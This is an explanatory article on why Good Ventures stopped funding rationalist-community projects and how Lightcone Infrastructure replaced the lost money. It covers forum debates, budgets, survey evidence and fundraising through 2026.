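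One LessWrong commenter objected that this version left out much of what Moskovitz had said, and that the omissions mostly made him look bad. In the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, the commenter suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for keeping his money away from bad things, found it draining to answer for work he had no time to examine, and hoped that new donors would share the load. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had been "confirming the broad strokes" while expressing frustration with specific misinterpretations.

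A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Moskovitz's main objection was to racism, and that calling it a concern for reputation made a moral disagreement look like vanity. The commenter admitted to knowing little of the background, and Moskovitz did not describe his objection that way in the thread. In Tremlett's thread about lost funding, another user saw nothing wrong with a donor refusing to fund right-wing ideas he thinks are bad, but thought it "a lot dodgier" to refuse, whatever he thinks of the ideas, in order to keep influence with the Democratic Party.

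On balance, the objection to Habryka's summary seems right. Moskovitz was trying to reduce reputational harm, among other things, but his complaint about paying for other people's platforms would make sense even if nobody found out who had paid.

### Did Manifest cause the decision?

Some forum users came to believe the withdrawal was a reaction to Manifest 2024. The forecasting conference ran at Lighthaven from 7 to 9 June, and critics accused several of its speakers and guests of promoting racist ideas. The Guardian published an article about the conference and Lightcone's FTX money on 16 June. One user later described Manifest as apparently the last in a series of problems that led to the withdrawal.

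The dates make it unlikely that the Manifest conference or the Guardian's article prompted the withdrawal. In his post of 14 June, Berger said that the directly affected grantees already knew. The Guardian's article appeared two days later, so it can't have prompted the decision. The conference had ended only five days before the post, so the donors would have had to choose several areas to leave, agree the details with Open Philanthropy and notify grantees in unrelated fields within a working week. Manifest would also be an unlikely reason to stop funding work on wild animals.

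Habryka dated the change months earlier, and he had some evidence. He told Muehlhauser that, until late 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff had assured him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. Muehlhauser denied that anyone could have relied on such a rule. Habryka also said that, during Lightcone's previous funding request, about 14 months before the June thread, Open Philanthropy kept him waiting for six months and then refused to fund anything except LessWrong. That shows its support was narrowing well before Manifest 2024, but not that Moskovitz was responsible.

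An earlier event could still have influenced him, since Manifest had also taken place at Lighthaven in 2023 and Moskovitz never named the event or the speaker he loathed. If he meant Manifest, he had funded it only indirectly. Good Ventures had given general support to Lightcone, which ran the venue, but one of the conference's organisers said in Tremlett's thread that it had never received Open Philanthropy money. After the announcement, Moskovitz cited a forum post "from last week" as a "frankly stark example" of rationalists making room for edgy behaviour, without saying which post. The argument over Manifest may well have strengthened his view, but he had almost certainly decided by then.

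### Ways to separate the donor from the grants

One commenter suggested an endowment, which could distance Moskovitz from the grants if the problem was that people blamed him for everything he funded. Good Ventures would make a single large gift to an independent organisation that made its own decisions, and could then truthfully say that it did not control them.

Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney. Many people in the city disliked Moskovitz for supporting Boudin, though he hadn't voted for him. In 2019 he had funded a group's unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. A public clarification helped only "a little on the margin".

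Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect Moskovitz's reputation, and he disliked adding layers to hide who supports what. He favoured one anyway because it would create a truly independent funder, and said he had argued for it many times over the years. By 2024 he thought it was too late. Moskovitz left open returning to the idea in some years if real plurality turned out to be impossible. The Boudin story is a good reason to doubt that an endowment would spare a donor criticism, but it isn't evidence about whether one would make grantees less dependent on one person's opinions.

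Moskovitz preferred to bring more donors into Open Philanthropy, which he hoped would give it "governance independence". Habryka doubted this would work, because he expected staff to keep considering Moskovitz's preferences when they advised other donors, and outsiders to keep associating Moskovitz with the results. He thought some staff should leave and set up a separate organisation if another donor arrived with more than about $200 million. Moskovitz conceded part of the point, because having FTX as a second big funder hadn't protected him. He wrote that outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview".

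Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic, since many think tanks had probably started with a single funder and later built their own reputations. Open Philanthropy's other donors have since given much more, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because Habryka was talking about one large donor who would need to trust the staff's independence.

Moskovitz had no objection to "a bunch of different orgs" either. Habryka has since started a project to reform grantmaking. The introduction to *Good discourse needs leadership*, Wolf Tivy's interview with him, puts the project at $35 million a quarter. One commenter warned in 2024 that additional funders might be less careful than Good Ventures about harm to the movement, and that journalists would still describe Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue, whoever paid for it.

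### Those who thought the withdrawal was right

Many people in the thread sympathised with Moskovitz. One commenter at first felt that something was going wrong, but after reading his explanations decided that this was "a step towards things working as they should". The commenter thought projects were better off with supporters who wholeheartedly believed in them, and that the best of the abandoned projects would probably find such supporters, though a few great ones might suffer in the meantime. Others pointed out that few large donors would spend hours answering their critics on a public forum.

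Some people didn't want Good Ventures to fund the rationalist community. One forum user said the community made effective altruism less rational and called the exit "a small victory for rationality". A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* who had read the podcast transcript called it "a self-indulgent whinge" that could by itself explain why Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures weren't interested in funding Lightcone.

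In *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish*, published on 25 June 2024, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit worried that effective altruists would reject too much. He distinguished the Rationalist community around Berkeley, with its own customs and in-jokes, from rationality in the ordinary sense of using evidence and reason to reach conclusions. He could understand why some people wanted distance from the community, but asked them to be clear about what they were leaving. He later added a note that the post was not about Manifest.

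One reply, in *I think two things are being conflated here into a 3rd position*, was that nobody opposes ordinary rationality, any more than they oppose kindness. The response was that people could still lose it through neglect if they didn't realise how many of effective altruism's good habits of thought had come from rationalists. That is a reasonable worry about effective altruism as a whole, but it applies less directly to Moskovitz, whose stated objection was to how the community practised its ideals.

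The argument was still going in May 2025, when an effective altruist who had learned reasoning skills from LessWrong listed criticisms of both sides in a personal essay, *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*: effective altruism cares too much for "image and respectability", and rationality "tolerates or encourages repulsive ideas". Only a quarter of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey identified as effective altruists, and the author thought most people who identified with one movement did not identify with the other.

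## What Lightcone lost and how it replaced the money

Open Philanthropy stopped supporting much of Lightcone's work in 2023. That year, it recommended two grants to Lightcone, together worth $2,960,000 over two years. Of this, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work. In June 2024, Good Ventures ruled out further grants to Lightcone, so the LessWrong funding could not be renewed.

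### The cut in 2023

These grants came about a year after the $4.5 million award of September 2022 and were probably the outcome of the request that Habryka said had kept him waiting six months. They were slightly more generous than he remembered because they covered new projects as well as LessWrong. Even so, continuing support fell from $2.25 million a year to about $1.3 million. The two awards nominally overlapped by about a year, so the drop in any single year may have been smaller.

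Habryka said Open Philanthropy had also declined to fund Lightspeed Grants, which used software that Lightcone had helped build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The software lets many evaluators and donors divide up money together. Habryka put it more mildly in Lightcone's late 2024 fundraising appeal, where he wrote that funders other than SFF had been less enthusiastic about this kind of work than about his other projects.

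He thought the work had also left Lightcone with fewer potential funders. He didn't feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, because he believed a programme that pays its own operator invites corruption. He also spent 10 to 20 percent of his time helping run the Long-Term Future Fund, so Lightcone had never applied to that fund or to the related EA Infrastructure Fund.

Good Ventures very probably made its last payment to Lightcone by the end of 2024, though Open Philanthropy's grant page doesn't give the date. A two-year award from autumn 2023 would have run until about autumn 2025, but Habryka wrote in late 2024 that Lightcone was no longer getting any money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, and his budget for the coming year didn't include another instalment.

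### From three funders to one-sixth of the money

In his late-2024 appeal, Habryka named three big funders: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. He treated them, "extremely roughly", as equal in size. The first two were gone, which left a third of the 2022 funding, and Lightcone could count on only half of that.

The reason was that FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued Lightcone to recover the Future Fund's grants. Lightcone settled by giving up about half of what it had received, and spent another 15 percent of the original amount on legal fees. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of whatever SFF's recommenders proposed for Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in proposals. Half of one-third is one-sixth, which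 Habryka called "really not very much".

SFF was also an awkward funder to depend on because roughly half of its recommenders had to abstain from judging Lightcone, usually due to friendships with its staff.

On these figures, Lightcone lost more funding because of FTX than because of Good Ventures. It lost five-sixths of its funding in total. FTX accounted for half of its funding, with a third coming from the Future Fund's own grants and a sixth from SFF money that went towards the settlement. Open Philanthropy accounted for another third, and had already made part of that cut in 2023.

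The June 2024 decision can't have caused Lightcone's contraction, which happened earlier. Habryka wrote that Lightcone went from an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million-a-year one during 2023. He didn't say whether the $8 million included the renovation of Lighthaven, which cost at least $6 million. If it did, some of the fall came from the renovation ending.

### The budget for 2025

Habryka posted the following budget under the appeal when asked for a breakdown. The last two rows add an interest payment on Lighthaven that Lightcone had postponed from November 2024 to March 2025.

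| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Core staff, six people | $1,400,000 |
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1,600,000 |
| Interest on the Lighthaven loan | $1,000,000 |
| Web hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| **Total costs** | **$4,450,000** |
| Expected Lighthaven income | −$2,550,000 |
| **Ordinary shortfall** | **$1,900,000** |
| Postponed interest payment | $1,000,000 |
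| **Money needed** | **$2,900,000** |

Lightcone rounded this up and asked for $3 million. If Open Philanthropy had renewed the LessWrong grant at the old rate of $1.3 million a year, the grant would have covered about two-thirds of the ordinary shortfall. The 2024 decision didn't shrink Lightcone, but it was a large part of why Lightcone had to ask the public for so much.

Some donors wanted to support a website and worried that they would be paying for a conference centre. Habryka answered that Lighthaven nearly paid for itself and that most of the ordinary shortfall came from LessWrong and the team's other activities. The table, which leaves out the core staff's time, supports his answer if that omission is justified. One of his colleagues estimated that slightly less than half of the year's donations would go to Lighthaven once that time and the postponed interest were counted.

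Another reader suggested cutting salaries in half. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already cut them by half on average for the previous six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. He didn't think this could last, because staff could earn about three times as much elsewhere and he expected to lose some of them.

### Did the funders still think Lightcone was worth the money?

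Habryka wrote that none of Lightcone's past funders had lowered their estimate of how much good it did per dollar, and that they had stopped funding it for mostly unrelated reasons. This claim was central to his case for donating, because a charity that good judges admire but cannot fund would be an unusually good place for other donors to give.

He was clearly right about FTX, which had collapsed, and SFF, which was recovering an advance. He was also largely right about the 2024 decision, since Moskovitz had said he didn't want responsibility for the rationalist community even if its work did good on balance.

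The claim is weaker for Open Philanthropy's own staff. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. But he said Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, because Good Ventures left, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He had no strong view of Lightcone's other projects, which Open Philanthropy had already given an exit grant in 2023. The grant page gives no reason. Staff may have expected trouble from the donors, or may have thought the projects weren't worth the money.

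### What Open Philanthropy's surveys measured

Habryka's best numerical evidence came from two surveys. Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, such as risks from AI, what had helped them enter the field or be more effective. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

Open Philanthropy weighted the answers to the 2020 survey by how valuable it expected each respondent's work to be, then compared the results with what each organisation had spent. A point of impact cost $46 at LessWrong, $88 at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and $273 at the Center for Applied Rationality. Only the SPARC summer programme had a lower figure than LessWrong, at $9, and it relied mostly on volunteers whose time the calculation left out. The comparison covered only some organisations, partly because some budgets were easier to get than others.

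The 2023 results that Habryka received showed how many respondents chose each influence as one of the four most important on them, rounded to the nearest five. They did not include costs. 80,000 Hours had 125 mentions, university groups 90, effective altruism conferences 70, LessWrong 40 (excluding Yudkowsky's writing), and Lightcone's other work 15.

Habryka then divided the mentions by his estimates of what each group had spent from 2020 to early 2023. Lightcone had 6.8 mentions per million dollars, 80,000 Hours had 6.4, university groups had about 5 and the conferences had 3.6. He called this "definitely an abuse of numbers" and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives.

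Even Lightcone's narrow lead is doubtful. Rounding could move its total of 55 mentions by up to five in either direction, enough to put it behind 80,000 Hours. The total may also count some people twice, since a respondent could choose both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work. Habryka reasonably left out the cost of building Lighthaven, because the campus was too new to have influenced the answers. For the same reason, the survey provides almost no evidence about whether Lighthaven was a good use of money.

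Rose pointed out the more basic problem that Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose careers had gone well by its own standards, so the results would miss most of the harm an organisation had done. Habryka himself thought the wider community had probably done about as much harm as good, though he credited Lightcone with reducing the harm.

The surveys also measure the average value of past spending, while a new donor needs to know how much good additional money would do. LessWrong's users write most of what appears on it, so doubling the budget wouldn't double the site's value. Rose guessed that the value of extra money fell perhaps three to ten times faster there than at many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number". The surveys are good evidence that LessWrong mattered to people in AI safety, but they can't show that Lightcone was the best place to give.

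### Doubts about Lightcone's spending

The bluntest complaint was that LessWrong cost too much for a website. One critic thought it could run on a tenth of the money, or even a hundredth. The servers are cheap, but most of the cost is staff. Habryka estimated that labour for the roughly four people working on the site cost about $800,000 a year. He said LessWrong would probably die within three or four years if development slowed sharply, as it had under its previous managers. A researcher who had worried that constant new features were making the site worse found this partly persuasive. Moderation also became harder in 2025, when new submissions more than tripled and many broke the site's rules on AI-generated text.

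Another commenter doubted that more activity on LessWrong was a benefit. They thought the site had drawn writers and readers away from independent blogs, and that its voting system encouraged groupthink. They valued Lighthaven much more and wanted Lightcone to split in two so that people could fund Lighthaven separately. Someone replied with comment counts from two blogs in early 2017, before LessWrong's relaunch. The counts were largely inconclusive, since one blog had been nearly silent and the other fairly lively.

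Some objections were about whom Lightcone helped. One critic urged people not to donate because Lighthaven had hosted a conference at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Habryka said he charged more for events he considered harmful, but wouldn't stop organisers from inviting people he disagreed with. Moskovitz had found a similar position so frustrating, but this critic thought Lightcone was too accommodating to AI companies.

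A donor who had given $100,000 the previous year decided not to give again in 2025. He admired LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about most conferences and about Lightcone's newer work on public influence, including the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. The report's team was satisfied with Lightcone's work but asked Habryka to state that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing its other activities or philosophy.

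### Large gifts, small gifts and conference fees

Individual donors had begun to replace Open Philanthropy's funding before Good Ventures withdrew. In 2023 Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. The two largest gifts together nearly equaled one year of funding from Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant.

The late-2024 appeal opened with a $150,000 gift from the LessWrong user drethelin, after whom Lightcone named a garden. About 600 people contributed just over $2 million in total, about $1 million short of the target. Lightcone had planned to borrow against a neighbouring building it owned if it couldn't make the postponed interest payment, but it didn't need the loan because further money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund arrived in mid-2025. Habryka didn't expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to give again,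 because he thought its new leaders would be more worried about their reputation.

Lighthaven's customers became at least as important as its donors. The campus took in about $3.2 million in 2025, well above the forecast, while Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations. But costs also rose, and Lighthaven still needed about $400,000 of those donations to break even. Its income was also less secure than it looked, because the training programme MATS had supplied about $1.2 million of it and was moving its next summer cohort to its own building.

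On 13 December 2025 Lightcone appealed for donations again, with less than a month's expenses in the bank. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025), Habryka asked for $2 million to continue as before and said he expected to shut Lightcone down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. SFF offered to add 12.5 percent to donations, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25 percent without the FTX repayment, which Habryka expected to be nearly complete if the appeal met its target. *Open Thread 413* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, promoted the appeal.

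By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards the $2 million goal. That was just enough to keep Lightcone open. The full total was probably higher, because the page belongs to a single donation website and Lightcone also accepted transfers and shares directly.

Lightcone had many more donors than before, but it still depended heavily on Tallinn. He had lent it the money for Lighthaven, supplied most of SFF's funds and helped pay for the FTX settlement. If he lost interest, Lightcone would have a harder time replacing him than it had replacing Good Ventures.

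### Lightcone's position in late 2026

In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a successor to the kind of work Open Philanthropy had declined to fund. Evaluators recommend grants, and donors decide whose advice to follow. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each gives in that round. Donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. Lightcone Commons complains on its website that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees".

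The platform could also help fund Lightcone. It charges donors 3 percent, plus another 2 percent for the evaluators. Habryka expected about $20 million of grants in the first round, which would bring Lightcone $600,000, and he hoped to run a round every three months. Two rounds of that size would bring in nearly as much as the LessWrong grant did in a year, though the 3 percent fee also has to cover the platform's running costs. The first round's grants had been decided by November 2026.

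As of early December 2026, Lightcone did not appear to have started a new fundraiser for its own costs. Many people in AI safety were waiting for money from Anthropic, the AI company that went public in November. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and there appears to be no public record of a gift from Anthropic staff to Lightcone since the listing.

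In December 2025 Habryka said he probably didn't want more than 40 percent of Lightcone's funding to come from the leading AI companies or their current employees. He regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy, and he worried that employees who knew one another might all stop giving if Lightcone disagreed with them. He still expected a windfall from those sources to help Lightcone indirectly, because donors who no longer had to support other AI safety groups would have more to give it.
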